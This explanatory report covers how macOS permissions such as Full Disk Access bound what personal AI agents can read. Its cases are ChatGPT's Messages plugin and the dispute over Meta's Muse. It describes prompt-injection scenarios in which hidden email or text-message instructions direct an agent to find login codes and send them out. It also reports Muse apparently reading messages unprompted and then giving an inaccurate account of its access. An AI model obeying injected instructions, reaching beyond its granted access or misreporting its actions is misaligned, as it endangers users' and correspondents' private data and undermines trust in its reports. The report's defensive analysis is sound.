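# How operating-system permissions such as Full Disk Access limit what personal AI agents can read

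## How macOS decides which files an app may read

A personal AI agent is a program built on a language model that chooses and carries out steps for one user, with access to that user's data and accounts. Such agents now run on people's own computers, which hold years of messages, mail, documents and browsing history. Some are desktop apps, and others are commands run in a terminal. How much of this data an agent can read depends first on the operating system. To read a file, a program must send a request to the kernel, the core of the system, which returns either the contents or an error.

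macOS, the operating system of the Mac, applies several checks to such a request, and Apple added them over nearly two decades. Unix permissions came with Mac OS X itself, access control lists in 2005, System Integrity Protection (which guards the system's own files) in 2015, and the privacy controls in roughly their present form in 2018. Together with the app sandbox that makes five barriers in the reckoning of The Eclectic Light Company's *Permissions, privacy and security* (2025), an article on a website about the inner workings of the Mac, and a request has to get past all of them. A post on Apple's *App Sandbox* developer forum, which an Apple support engineer who signs as Quinn last revised in September 2026, adds Endpoint Security, a mechanism through which other companies' security products can veto a file operation.

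Whether a personal agent can read a file depends almost entirely on Unix permissions, the app sandbox and the privacy system. Any of them can block access on its own, so the order of the checks seldom affects the outcome. The error message helps identify which one blocked the read. Unix permissions and access control lists produce "Permission denied", while the sandbox and the privacy system produce "Operation not permitted".

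### User accounts and Unix permissions

Each file on a Mac has an owner and a set of flags that determine whether the owner, a group of users and everyone else may read, write or execute it. A program normally runs with the rights of the account that launched it. If Alice and Bob share a Mac, an app that Alice starts can open any file Alice can open, but not Bob's private files. Access control lists add finer rules to this scheme, though their only common use today is to stop anyone from deleting standard folders such as Documents.

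Unix permissions separate one user from another, but they apply equally to all the programs Alice runs. They would let a weather widget she installs read her mail just as her mail app does. The remaining layers distinguish between programs.

### The app sandbox

The App Sandbox limits which files an app can read and write. The developer turns it on with an entitlement, a declaration in the app's code signature that neither the user nor the running app can change afterwards. According to Apple's *Accessing files from the macOS App Sandbox*, macOS creates a private folder for the app, called its container, in ~/Library/Containers when the app first launches (~ is the user's home folder). The app can read and write freely there. Outside the container, it can access only files the user gives it, a built-in list of system locations, and any locations named in its other entitlements, such as the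 Music folder.

A user can give a running sandboxed app access to another file by choosing it in the Open panel, the standard window for selecting files. If she chooses a folder, the access covers everything inside it, at any depth. The access ends when the app quits, unless the app has saved a special kind of bookmark that lets it renew the access.

Apple requires apps distributed through the Mac App Store to use the sandbox, according to its *App Sandbox* documentation. Developers who offer an app on their own website can leave it off, and many makers of desktop agents do. One likely reason is that any process a sandboxed app starts inherits the sandbox, even a built-in program such as the command shell. An agent that works by running commands would therefore have every command restricted to the same few folders. In a post on Apple's forum titled *Why can’t sandboxed mac app store apps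 have full disk access*, a developer described a similar problem. The App Store build of a coding app could not use an AI command-line tool on the same Mac, while test builds could. This is a single report, but it fits the inheritance rule. The sandbox doesn't restrict an agent that runs outside it, so the privacy system has to limit which files that agent can read.

### Transparency, Consent and Control

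Transparency, Consent and Control (TCC) is the part of macOS that controls whether an app may reach protected data such as messages, contacts or the Documents folder. Developers cannot opt out of it. According to *TCC and the macOS Platform Sandbox Policy* (2024), macOS applies a system-wide sandbox policy to every process, whether or not the app has its own sandbox. The policy sorts files into storage classes, around 130 in macOS 15.1, including one for Safari's folders and another for Downloads. For some kinds of access, it requires the user's approval. When an app tries to list a protected folder, the kernel sends the request to a helper process called sandboxd, which forwards it to tccd, the process that manages the user's decisions. Programs running as root, the administrator account, go through the same check.

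Apple does not document the exact list of protected locations, and the list has grown from version to version. The settings show separate permissions for contacts, calendars, reminders and photos. For folders, the best evidence comes from The Eclectic Light Company's *Privacy: Which folders are protected in Tahoe?* (2026), which tested macOS 26.4 with a small unsandboxed app called Insent. The app needed consent to list the contents of Desktop, Documents, Downloads and iCloud Drive, though the tester could find no switch for withdrawing consent for iCloud Drive. A solid-state drive connected after login was protected, but a spare volume on a backup drive that the Mac mounted at startup was not. The tests found no other protected locations among the standard folders in the user's home folder. On this evidence, any unsandboxed app that the user runs can read a folder of contracts or source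 code that sits directly in the home folder.

The first time an app tries to read a protected folder, macOS shows an alert with the app's name, the folder's name and two buttons, Don't Allow and OK. It applies the user's answer from then on without showing the alert again. Fileside (2024), the maker of a Mac app, points out that after a refusal, the user has to turn the permission on by hand under Files and Folders in System Settings. A process outside a graphical login session gets no alert, and macOS denies it access unless an answer is already on record.

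The Eclectic Light Company's *Privacy: Files & Folders or Full Disk Access?* (2026) reproduces system log extracts that show the order in which TCC checks permissions. In these extracts, TCC first looks for Full Disk Access, the broadest file permission. If the app lacks it, TCC looks for a permission for the particular folder, and the alert appears only if TCC finds neither an approval nor a denial. An app with Full Disk Access can therefore read Documents even if the user has turned off its Documents switch in System Settings. That switch blocks the app from Documents only when the app lacks Full Disk Access. Turning off Full Disk Access doesn't block any folder by itself, but it brings the folder settings back into force.

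#### Other apps' data

Since macOS 14, when an app tries to open a sandboxed app's container, the system first asks the user for permission. According to Apple's developer guide, approving an unsandboxed app gives it access to every sandboxed app's container, not just the one it tried to open, until it quits.

Unsandboxed apps often keep their data in ~/Library/Application Support, which long had no comparable protection, though this seems to be changing. *Golden Gate Application Support Protection*, a blog post about macOS 27, quotes a researcher who noticed that Terminal could no longer access Firefox's profile folder but could still access a password manager's folder next to it. The researcher traced the difference to a fixed list of protected apps inside sandboxd and had seen no documentation of it. An agent's ability to read an app's data without special permission may therefore depend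 on whether Apple has put that app on the list.

#### Files the user picks in the Open panel

Choosing a file in the Open panel also counts as permission under TCC, which treats the choice as a sign of the user's intent and shows no alert. Dragging a file onto an app or double-clicking a document has the same effect. The Open panel runs as a separate process, so the app does not see the list of files.

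Selecting a folder in an app's Open panel can give the app access that System Settings doesn't show. The Eclectic Light Company's *Why you can’t trust Privacy & Security* (2026) demonstrated this with an app called Insent, which had permission to read Documents and lost access when that permission was withdrawn in System Settings. Selecting the Documents folder once in Insent's Open panel then let the app read it without the panel too, while System Settings still showed its access as off. Undoing this took a Terminal command and a restart.

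The Eclectic Light Company's *Privacy: How locations are protected* (2026) explains this, partly by inference: choosing the folder leaves a marker on it called com.apple.macl, and the kernel acts on the marker without consulting TCC. The resulting access is limited to the chosen folder. It should not extend to the user's mail or messages, since Apple says that even an app given access to all of ~/Library cannot read the Mail folder inside it on that basis. Still, someone who once chose Documents for an agent and later switched off its access could wrongly assume that the agent can no longer read the folder.

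#### The attribution chain

One app often consists of several processes, and TCC has to establish whose permissions apply to each. macOS uses heuristics to trace a running process to the app responsible for it, along a path called the attribution chain. A helper tool inside an app counts as the app, so the alert shows the app's name and the user's answer covers the whole app. Commands typed into Terminal count as Terminal, so an agent started from a terminal has the terminal's permissions. In Quinn's experience, the heuristics work reasonably well and fail most often when a process does something unusual, such as detaching itself to run in the background.

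#### How a permission sticks to an app

TCC also has to recognise an app the next time it runs. *macOS permissions*, from the developers of the personal AI agent OpenClaw, explains that macOS ties a grant to the app's code signature, its bundle identifier (a unique name, here ai.openclaw.mac) and its path on disk. If any of these changes, macOS treats the app as new. An impostor that only copies a trusted app's name therefore doesn't get its permissions. An app without a stable signature loses its permissions with every new build.

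macOS cannot distinguish a script's file operations from those of the interpreter that runs it. A permission for Python or for node, which runs JavaScript, can therefore extend to every script that runs through the same copy of the interpreter.

### Full Disk Access

Full Disk Access is the single macOS permission that lets an app read nearly all TCC-protected files at once. Apple's *Change Privacy & Security settings on Mac* defines it as access to every file on the computer. That covers what other apps store, among them Home, Safari, Messages and Mail, as well as Time Machine backups and some administrative settings that apply to everyone who uses the Mac. Safari's files include its browsing history.

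The user must grant Full Disk Access in System Settings, because macOS doesn't show an alert asking for it as it does for the Documents folder. The user opens Privacy & Security, then Full Disk Access, adds the app with the + button if it isn't listed, and turns on its switch. Often the app must quit and reopen before the change takes effect. Apple's *Controlling app access to files in macOS* requires this explicit step, and no entitlement or code can replace it. An app can be on the list without having the permission. According to the notes to *FullDiskAccess*, a code package for developers, an app that uses the package to check whether it has the permission is added to the list with its switch off.

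Full Disk Access is broader than its name suggests. Files and Folders permissions apply to one user, but Full Disk Access applies to the whole Mac, so if Alice grants it to an app, the app also has it when Bob runs it. It also includes some narrower permissions. For example, the command-line tool macos-messages, which prints a user's message history, looks up correspondents' names in the Contacts database and needs no separate permission for contacts once it has Full Disk Access. Before macOS 27, Full Disk Access even covered TCC's own records. Apple has now moved the user's TCC database, and *Golden Gate Application Support Protection* welcomes the move because attackers with Full Disk Access could previously alter the user's privacy settings.

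Full Disk Access lifts TCC's restrictions on files, but it does not override Unix permissions or access control lists. The Eclectic Light Company's *Permissions, privacy and TCC* states that privacy settings can only limit access further than permissions already do. An agent that runs in Alice's account with Full Disk Access still cannot read Bob's private files or a file that only root may read. System Integrity Protection also still stops it from modifying system files.

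Newer versions of macOS may have exceptions to Full Disk Access. In a post titled *macOS Tahoe 26.4* on Apple's discussion site, a user reported that Terminal and another terminal app, both with Full Disk Access, could not read files in Documents that a third-party developer tool had written and marked with com.apple.macl. If the user is right about the cause, the marker that gives one app access to a file can also block another app that has Full Disk Access, but this rests on one person's account.

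### Four attempts to open chat.db

The Messages app keeps conversations in chat.db, an SQLite database at ~/Library/Messages/chat.db. Suppose Alice is logged in and a program running in her account tries to open her copy. The first row of the table covers a sandboxed app to which she has given no extra access.

| Program | Unix permissions | App sandbox | TCC | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandboxed app | Allow | Refuses | Cannot reverse the refusal | Error; the sandbox decided |
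| Unsandboxed app without Full Disk Access | Allow | Does not apply | Refuses | Error; TCC decided |
| The same app with Full Disk Access | Allow | Does not apply | Allows | File opens; TCC decided |
| Command in a terminal that has Full Disk Access | Allow | Does not apply | Allows, on the terminal's permission | File opens; TCC decided, through the attribution chain |

Unix permissions allow the request every time because Alice owns both the file and the process. The file is outside the sandboxed app's container. Apple's developer guide discusses Full Disk Access for sandboxed apps, so the result in the first row could change if Alice granted that access.

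In the second row, macOS shows no alert. The app receives the error "Operation not permitted", and Alice may never learn of the attempt unless the app reports it. Restarting the app as root would not help, because TCC's restrictions also apply to root.

With the permission in place, TCC's first check succeeds and the app can read the whole database file at any time. TCC controls access by file, so Alice cannot limit the app to one conversation or the last month.

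macos-messages works as described in the fourth row. Its setup instructions tell the user to grant Full Disk Access to the terminal app and then restart it. Someone who runs the tool in a code editor's terminal pane has to grant the permission to the editor instead. In both cases the permission goes to a program that was never meant to read messages, and every other command run in that terminal gets the same access.

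### System-enforced and app-enforced limits

In the first two rows of the table, the operating system refused access. Such a refusal is a system-enforced limit, meaning one that the operating system imposes and the app cannot lift by itself. The App Sandbox counts as one even though the developer chooses to enable it, because the app cannot turn it off while running.

An app-enforced limit depends entirely on the app's own code. For example, macos-messages opens chat.db in read-only mode, and its documentation states that it uploads nothing. Both may well be true, but Full Disk Access doesn't enforce either limit, so users have to trust the app's code, including any changes made in later updates.

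Agents tend to have both system-enforced and app-enforced limits, and their settings screens can make the two look alike. To take a photo, OpenClaw needs the macOS camera permission, which the system enforces, and its own camera switch turned on, which the app enforces. Turning on OpenClaw's switches for camera access or control of the computer requires a confirmation in which Cancel is the default. Turning a feature off does not necessarily revoke the macOS permission it uses. For example, OpenClaw has an optional setting that detects whether the user is active in other apps, and switching it off does not change the macOS Accessibility permission, which allows an app to control the Mac.

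The same goes for connectors, each of which links an agent to one data source, such as Messages or Mail. If an agent has Full Disk Access and the user switches off its Messages connector, macOS will still let the agent's process open chat.db, so whether it does depends on the agent.

### What changes when the app is an agent

Full Disk Access predates personal AI agents. The Eclectic Light Company's *Privacy: protected folders* recommends it for apps that need to reach files everywhere, such as backup programs and duplicate finders, provided that the user trusts both the app and its supplier. A backup program reads everything, but its code determines in advance that it will copy the files to another disk. An agent uses a language model to choose which files to read as it works. If asked when the plumber is coming, it might search the calendar, then the mail, then several years of messages.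 TCC can check whether the app may open chat.db, but not whether answering the question requires it.

Many agents rely on a language model that runs on a company's servers, so they may have to send file contents off the Mac to answer a request. TCC's file check does not restrict this, because it applies only when the agent opens a file. The App Sandbox requires an entitlement for outgoing network connections, but a sandboxed agent needs that entitlement to use a remote model, and an agent outside the sandbox can connect without it.

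In a prompt injection attack, an agent reads content containing hidden instructions and follows them as if its user had given them. The user's request and the email that the agent opens to fulfil it both reach the language model as text, and the model may fail to tell them apart. For example, an email might contain a line in white type on a white background telling the agent to look in Messages for recent login codes and put them in its reply. If the agent complies, the request for chat.db comes from the app that Alice approved, with the right signature and a valid permission, so TCC allows it. If Alice had never granted Full Disk Access, the email could still have misled the agent, but the attempt to open chat.db would have failed with an error.

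## ChatGPT's Apple Messages plugin and the width of Full Disk Access

On 20 August 2026, OpenAI released a plugin that connects ChatGPT to Apple's Messages app on a Mac. According to the release notes in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business* (2026), the plugin can read and search iMessage, SMS and RCS conversations (RCS is the newer standard replacing SMS) and can prepare or send messages. It runs only on Macs with Apple silicon, and only in two parts of the ChatGPT desktop app, Work (an agent for longer tasks) and Codex (an agent for writing software). Ordinary ChatGPT chats can't use it. The plugin is available on every plan, but the user has to install it first.

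A user might ask which of yesterday's messages still need an answer, or when a friend's flight lands. The plugin can also analyse the whole archive, which The Next Web's *OpenAI ships a Messages plugin that summarises who you talk to* describes as far more revealing than drafting a text.

### The permissions it asks for

Fortune's *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts* (Sataua, 2026) lists three macOS permissions that the user must approve: AppleScript, Accessibility and Full Disk Access. Business Standard's *ChatGPT Apple Messages Plugin* adds a fourth, access to contacts.

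Full Disk Access lets the app open chat.db. That is enough to read every conversation stored there, but not to send anything through Messages.

AppleScript is a language that lets one app send commands to another. macOS calls the permission to send these commands Automation, and the user grants it separately for each app that will receive them. With only Automation for Messages, ChatGPT could send texts but couldn't open chat.db. AiMessage, another tool that works with Messages, also uses Full Disk Access for reading and Automation for sending, according to its documentation, *Permissions*.

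The Accessibility permission, made for aids such as screen readers, lets an app read text in other apps' windows, press their buttons and type into them. OpenAI also relies on it for Computer Use, which lets Codex operate other apps. MacRumors' *OpenAI's Codex Can Now Use Your Mac Even When It's Locked* (2026) explains that Computer Use needs Accessibility and Screen Recording to let Codex click, type, navigate menus and use the clipboard in apps the user has allowed. The list of allowed apps is part of OpenAI's software. macOS grants Accessibility for the whole Mac, so the permission by itself would let ChatGPT operate Messages, a browser or a banking app.

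The contacts permission lets ChatGPT match phone numbers to names. Refusing it might not hide the names, since an app with Full Disk Access can read the Contacts database directly, as macos-messages does.

Together, the permissions let ChatGPT read any conversation, work out who wrote it and reply in the user's name. This makes prompt injection more dangerous, because anyone who knows Alice's phone number can put text into her chat.db. A stranger's message might tell the agent to find a bank's login code in another thread and text it to a certain number. The agent would need Full Disk Access to look up the code in chat.db and Automation to text it, though without Automation it could still try to send the code by some other route. Once it has both permissions, Alice depends on the model to ignore the instruction and on ChatGPT to ask her before it sends anything.

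According to Engadget's *ChatGPT on Mac can now read and respond to Apple iMessages*, which relays a Bloomberg report, the user first agrees to let ChatGPT use the Mac's message history, on a permissions screen that appears during installation, and then turns on Full Disk Access in System Settings. Engadget concludes that nobody would install the plugin by accident. That seems right, but a user could still misjudge what she has agreed to, because the first screen mentions only messages and Full Disk Access covers much more. The first screen probably comes from ChatGPT, since macOS has no specific permission for Messages.

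### The limits OpenAI describes

OpenAI has described four main limits on the plugin, all enforced by the app. ChatGPT reads the user's messages only when a request calls for it, doesn't build an index of them, stores conversations on the Mac by default, and asks for approval before sending a message.

An app that can open chat.db can also copy the whole file, so macOS would not prevent ChatGPT from building an index. Full Disk Access also remains in force when Alice has not asked about her messages, including overnight and while she is using ChatGPT for something else. OpenAI told Fortune that ChatGPT does not start reading messages when the plugin is installed, and that the user must specifically request information from Messages. Software inside ChatGPT, presumably the language model, has to determine whether the user has made such a request.

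According to Sataua, the ChatGPT desktop app keeps conversations on the user's computer by default, including any message text in them. If the user chooses to store a conversation in the cloud, its message text is stored there too. The text can stay there until they delete it, and it can inform Memories, the details ChatGPT retains about a user for later chats. OpenAI's July release notes likewise state that cloud conversations in Work sync between devices, while local ones stay on the computer. An older OpenAI help page, *How is data retained in the macOS app*, states that files uploaded through the Mac app go to the cloud. This page probably describes the earlier app, which OpenAI replaced in July 2026, but it could easily mislead a user who finds it.

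Storing a conversation locally doesn't keep its text on the Mac, because ChatGPT's models run on OpenAI's servers and the app has to send them any messages to be summarised. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *ChatGPT gets all up in your iMessages* notes that OpenAI processes what passes through ChatGPT, whether or not users also choose to save it with the company. *Is AI Reading Your Attorney-Client Text Message?*, from the law firm Holland & Hart, reports OpenAI as saying that the plugin processes message content locally by default. The plugin may search chat.db locally, but it can hardly produce the summary that way. The Next Web complains that the release notes don't specify which parts of a conversation leave the machine.

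Proton, a company that sells privacy software, objects that no technical safeguard on the Mac confines ChatGPT to Messages, and that a later update could start using the access for other data without a new permission prompt. Proton sells a rival assistant, which its article recommends, but it is right on this point, because an ordinary update doesn't change the details macOS uses to recognise the app. Proton also warns that a bug or a malicious instruction could do more damage in an app with such wide access. ChatGPT's Mac app turned out to have a security flaw in September 2026.

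None of this is evidence that OpenAI breaks its own limits, and neither Proton nor the experts Fortune interviewed claim that it does. The limit that the operating system enforces is the permission itself, which Alice can withdraw at any time. Proton recommends withdrawing it whenever the plugin is not in use, though she has to open System Settings each time.

### The approval prompt and its known defect

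Before ChatGPT sends a message, it shows the user the text and recipients and asks for approval. macOS asks for Automation permission only once, not for each message, so this check also exists only in OpenAI's software. iClarified's *ChatGPT for Mac Adds Apple Messages Plugin* (2026), which reports the contents of OpenAI's guide to the plugin, describes two approval options. "Allow once" covers a single message, while "Always allow sending to this chat" turns off the prompt for that conversation until the user removes the chat from a list in ChatGPT's settings.

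OpenAI warns that standing approval removes the last chance to review a message. It also advises users to keep approving each message in conversations that might contain misleading or untrusted instructions, according to Business Standard. The risk is prompt injection, and users can't easily tell which conversations carry it, because even a close friend may forward a text that someone else wrote.

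The prompt also has a defect, which OpenAI acknowledges. According to iClarified, Messages may be unable to display the confirmation needed to send when the user sets a task to "Full access" or otherwise disables approval prompts. ("Full access" is a ChatGPT setting for how freely a task may act and is separate from Full Disk Access.) OpenAI suggests switching the task to "Ask for approval" or "Approve for me" as a workaround.

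The Next Web instead says that certain tasks can disable the approval prompt, and treats this as a failure of the safety mechanism. If ChatGPT needs a confirmation that it can't show, the message merely stays unsent, but if it sends the message anyway, the user loses the only check on what goes out in her name. The wording that iClarified reports fits the unsent message better, because it calls the confirmation "needed", and neither outlet reports a message sent without approval. Still, a user who has turned off prompts for a coding task may not see one when the same task uses Messages.

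It is not clear whether OpenAI has fixed this defect. Its *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026) mention no fix in the entries from 9 September to 26 October, nor does *Note de lansare* (2026), the Romanian edition of its general release notes, in the entries from 12 to 16 November. This is weak evidence that the defect remains, because companies often repair small faults without announcing them.

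Business customers' administrators can also disable the plugin through the setting that governs Computer Use. Employees can't reverse that decision, but it too takes effect in OpenAI's software and leaves the app's Full Disk Access in place.

### A summary of one thread

Suppose Alice asks ChatGPT to summarise what Bob has written to her this week. OpenAI gave Fortune almost the same example, and said that ChatGPT would read that thread in response. ChatGPT has to find Bob's number, look up the conversation in chat.db, extract the recent messages and pass them to the model.

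If Alice's database holds 150,000 messages and she and Bob exchanged 60 this week, the task needs only one message in 2,500. Full Disk Access exposes all of them, along with a lot of data unrelated to Messages.

| | What the task needs | What Full Disk Access exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | The thread with Bob | Every thread in chat.db |
| Period | One week | As far back as the Mac's history goes |
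| People | Alice and Bob | Everyone who has written to Alice or shared a group chat with her |
| Other data | Bob's entry in Contacts | Mail, Safari history, Home data, backups, protected folders |
| Duration | Seconds | Until Alice withdraws the permission |

If ChatGPT works as OpenAI describes, it uses only what is in the middle column. The right-hand column shows what Alice could lose if something goes wrong. If the model mistakes one Bob for another, it might open the wrong thread, which is embarrassing at worst, but a hidden instruction in one of Bob's messages could send the agent to Alice's mail.

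Alice grants Full Disk Access to the whole ChatGPT app, which includes Codex, a tool that writes and runs code. Under the attribution rules, macOS should normally attribute a command that Codex starts to ChatGPT, so a script for renaming photos could also open chat.db unless OpenAI confines it separately.

### Why OpenAI could not ask for less

OpenAI could not request a narrower permission because macOS has a separate permission for contacts but not for messages. Clay, an app for keeping track of contacts, had the same problem with its integration. Clay's *Why does the iMessage and Phone Log integration require full disk access?* explains that the company tries to request as few permissions as possible, that recent versions of macOS restrict message data, and that "there's no more restrictive access we can ask for". Clay promises to change the integration if Apple offers a narrower permission.

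Clay has an interest in making its request look unavoidable, but AiMessage and macos-messages require the same permission. OpenAI told Fortune that its plugin relies on existing macOS capabilities, not a new interface Apple built for ChatGPT.

An agent without Full Disk Access could use Accessibility to scroll through Messages and read the text in its window. This would be slow, and Accessibility is also a broad permission, since it gives control over other apps. OpenAI's *Computer Use* advises developers to prefer a dedicated plugin for getting data and to keep visual control for tasks that require it. The narrowest way to get a thread summarised is still to copy its messages into ChatGPT by hand, which exposes nothing else. There are proposals for narrower permissions, but a developer who wants to search messages today has to request Full Disk Access.

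Apple could change this, but shutting out OpenAI alone would be difficult. Engadget notes that Apple repeatedly disabled Beeper Mini, a chat app that used iMessage without permission, until its maker gave up. Unlike Beeper Mini, which had to connect to Apple's servers, ChatGPT reads a file on the user's disk, and The Next Web points out that blocking such access would break a good deal of legitimate software. Fortune asked Apple whether it had anticipated this use of its permissions and whether it was considering more safeguards, but received no immediate answer.

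### The people who never agreed

The person who installs the plugin can weigh these risks, but nobody asks the people they message. Paul Walsh, a security and privacy expert, told Fortune that if he installed the plugin, the people he messages "will never know" that a third party had access and would never receive a notice. In a group chat, one member who installs the plugin gives it access to the whole thread, including what the other members wrote years before the plugin existed.

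Walsh compares the plugin to spyware. Dave Richardson, chief technology officer of the mobile security company Lookout, finds the word "a little too strong", because spyware takes data without the user's permission and this feature is off by default. The plugin isn't spyware for Alice, who has given permission, but the distinction is less clear for Bob, who hasn't.

They agree that the plugin doesn't break end-to-end encryption, which prevents the network and the messaging company from reading a message on its way between two devices. ChatGPT reads the message after Alice's Mac has received and decrypted it. Walsh worries more about a copy on OpenAI's servers, which hackers, insiders or governments might reach even if Apple couldn't supply the same conversation.

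According to Sataua, OpenAI replied that the plugin runs locally by default, reads messages only on request, and does not automatically upload or index the history. If that is accurate, it greatly reduces how much of Bob's writing reaches OpenAI, but it doesn't address the complaint that Bob is never told. He also has no say when Alice saves a conversation to the cloud or, on a personal plan, leaves on the setting that lets OpenAI train models on her chats. Proton reports that this setting is on by default for personal plans.

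The plugin differs from a screenshot mainly in how little effort it takes to expose someone's messages. To expose ten years of Bob's messages by screenshot, Alice would have to find and copy them. With the plugin, she can ask one question about all of them, perhaps without thinking of Bob. It is still fair to object to singling out the plugin, because Alice could always have taken a screenshot of Bob's message or pasted it into ChatGPT. Freedom of the Press Foundation calls this a problem of trust between people that existed before AI and affects every encrypted messenger. Walsh answers that a screenshot is one person breaking a confidence, while the plugin lets a third party into the conversation.

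The consequences are more serious when Alice has a professional duty of confidentiality. Holland & Hart gives the example of texts between lawyers and clients, and Proton points out that a message sent to a doctor or journalist could reach ChatGPT because the recipient used the plugin. Proton suggests that users ask their contacts before letting ChatGPT process their conversations, but this depends entirely on the user's goodwill.

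## The dispute over Meta's Muse and a journalist's messages

According to OpenAI, its plugin reads messages only when the user asks about them. In September 2026, Meta's Muse, another personal AI agent, brought up one of Jason Aten's private conversations unprompted. Aten, a technology columnist for the American business magazine Inc., said he had never let Muse read his messages. Meta answered that macOS would have stopped Muse from reading them unless he had allowed it. The published evidence makes it likely that Muse had Full Disk Access on Aten's Mac at some point, but it doesn't show that he also agreed to let Muse read his messages.

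### The suggestion and Muse's explanation

Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026, and Aten soon installed it on an iPhone and a Mac mini. He uses the Mac mini specifically to test new agents, according to Tom's Hardware's *Meta's Muse AI agent accused of accessing sensitive user data*. He gave Muse some simple tasks, and it offered to help him come up with article ideas.

Muse later sent such an idea to Aten's iPhone. Aten had been talking in Messages with Stephen Robles, his podcast cohost, about the new iPhone 18 Pro and the decision to stick with last year's model. Muse proposed an article on the subject and offered to do more research. Volný's *Metin agent Muse tvrdil, že viděl jen notifikace*, a Czech report on the case, adds that the notification mentioned a message from Aten's editor about a Monday deadline. If so, Muse had information from at least two conversations.

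Accounts differ slightly on the date. Volný gives Saturday 19 September. TecnoAndroid's Italian report, *macOS, Apple cambia l’Accesso completo al disco dopo il caso Muse*, puts the case two weeks before Apple's announcement on Friday 2 October. That would be 18 September, though "two weeks" may be approximate. The difference hardly affects the argument, but anyone searching the Mac's logs would need the exact date.

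Meta describes Muse as an agent that remembers information it rates as important and later proposes next steps, so the unprompted suggestion was not in itself a malfunction. Muse runs on a virtual machine on Meta's servers, which stores the user's data and connected services, so information the Mac app collected could easily lead to a notification on the phone. The Mac is the more likely source because iOS has no permission like Full Disk Access that would let an app read Messages.

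When Aten asked Muse where it had got the information, it replied that the Mac app could read incoming notifications and had passed the context to the iPhone app. It also denied reading his actual messages or having access to his chat histories. Aten didn't believe this, because he thought notification previews could not account for so much detail.

Another reason to doubt the explanation is that Messages shows a banner for texts the user receives, but not for texts the user sends. If Aten had typed that he was keeping last year's phone, no banner on his Mac would have contained those words unless Robles repeated them in a reply. The full thread would show whether Aten wrote them and whether Robles repeated them.

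### What row 187,462 shows

After looking further, Aten concluded that Muse was syncing a local Messages database. The syncing had reached row 187,462, which became the best-known detail of the case. Many readers took the number as proof that Muse had copied his whole message history.

It isn't clear where Aten saw the number. Tom's Hardware doesn't specify, while Volný writes that Aten checked the local Messages database, chat.db, on his Mac. Taken literally, that would be odd, because there is no reason for Apple's Messages app to record another app's progress in chat.db. A program that syncs from chat.db would normally keep its bookmark in its own files. Aten may have found the number in Muse's settings, in its files or in one of its replies.

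How far to trust the number depends on its source. A progress file written by ordinary code is usually accurate. A reply from the language model is much weaker evidence, especially since Meta itself says Muse's first explanation was wrong.

SQLite, the database format of chat.db, numbers each row of an ordinary table, normally giving a new row a number one higher than the highest already in the table. A table with a row numbered 187,462 could therefore hold far fewer messages than that. Deleting messages leaves gaps in the numbering, and Messages also uses rows for things few people would count as messages, such as a heart added to someone's text or a notice that a group has a new name.

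Syncing programs often keep track of what they have read by storing the last row number they reached, then requesting only higher-numbered rows the next time. Suppose the highest row in Aten's database was 187,400 when the syncing began. A program that read only new messages could start there and reach row 187,462 after reading 62 rows. A program that copied the whole archive would reach the same row after starting at row 1. According to Volný, Aten takes the number to mean thousands of items from his history. That may be right, but it depends on where the syncing started.

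The number also doesn't measure how much Muse uploaded. A program can read a row and discard it, store it on the Mac, or send it to a server. The summary of AppleInsider's *Meta Muse AI reportedly read Mac Messages without consent* (2026) nevertheless claims that Muse was uploading past and present messages to Meta's cloud. If the Mac was the source, some information from the Robles thread left it, because the suggestion arrived on the phone. Muse could have sent the full text or a one-line summary.

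Even so, if the number is genuine, Muse must have read chat.db or a copy of it, because notifications don't display row numbers. That would contradict Muse's statement that it had no access to chat histories. Aten could check the number by looking up the highest row in his own database around 19 September. If it was close to 187,462, Muse is very unlikely to have made the number up, but if it was only 90,000, the number is wrong and the case for a database sync is much weaker.

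### Meta's reply

David Singleton, an executive at Meta Superintelligence Labs, Meta's AI division, replied to Aten on Threads, and Andy Stone, Meta's vice president of communications, followed on X on 30 September. The Argentine broadcaster Cadena 3's *Meta desmiente que su agente Muse haya leído mensajes privados sin permiso* gives the fullest account of both replies.

Stone wrote that the Messages integration in Muse's Mac app is optional. Muse can read the content of messages only if the user has turned on both Full Disk Access and Muse's Messages connector.

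Singleton gave a more technical answer, describing three separate permission steps in the app and protections in macOS itself, and said that even a bug in Muse could not bypass them. The user first chooses to give Muse Full Disk Access, which enables the options for setting its level of access to Messages. Cadena 3 and NDTV Profit's *Meta Pushes Back On Muse Privacy Claims, Says Message Access Requires Permissions* both list the levels as none, read-only and read, but the third is presumably an error for a level that also allows sending. The user probably has to restart the app too, as Full Disk Access often requires.

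Singleton also rejected the story about notifications, saying the AI had become confused and described the events incorrectly. He referred Aten to Meta's page on Muse's security architecture and to its bug bounty programme, which pays people who report flaws. Engadget's *Apple sounds the alarm on AI agents and 'Full Disk Access'* sums up Meta's position: if Aten's messages synced, he must have opted in. This leaves open whether they did sync, which Meta should be able to check on its own servers.

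Aten disputes both parts of this. He says that Full Disk Access was off when Muse read his messages, and that Muse did not appear in the macOS list of apps for that permission. On the connector, Heer (2026) quotes him in *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS* as saying that he "had explicitly declined to connect Messages" but later found Messages enabled in Muse's settings.

That last detail is hard to reconcile with Singleton's description. If the Messages options are disabled whenever Full Disk Access is off, Aten shouldn't have found the connector on. Someone may have turned it on while Muse had Full Disk Access, and it may have stayed on after Muse lost the permission. Alternatively, Muse's settings screen may have shown the wrong state, or Aten may be mistaken about one of the two settings.

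### The weaker of the two settings

Meta presents Full Disk Access and the connector as two permissions that Muse needs before it can read the data, but macOS enforces only Full Disk Access. The table shows what each combination of the two allows, assuming that macOS works as intended and that Muse has no other way to reach the data.

| Full Disk Access | Messages connector | Can Muse open chat.db? | What prevents Muse from reading messages |
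|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | No | macOS and Muse's own code |
| Off | On | No | macOS |
| On | Off | Yes | Muse's own code |
| On | On | Yes | Nothing |

Singleton's claim about bugs holds as long as Full Disk Access is off, because a fault in Muse's code doesn't change what macOS allows. The claim fails if Full Disk Access is on and the connector is off, because a bug that ignored the connector or switched it on by mistake could expose every conversation on the Mac.

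Patrick Wardle, a macOS security expert, questioned Meta's denial, noting that an app with Full Disk Access can technically read any file that doesn't belong to root, including browsing history, browser cookies and chats, according to TecnoAndroid. Once Muse has the permission, only its own programming keeps it from reading Messages. Wardle had also found a flaw through which other programs could take control of Muse, according to РБК-Україна's *Скандал з iMessage*.

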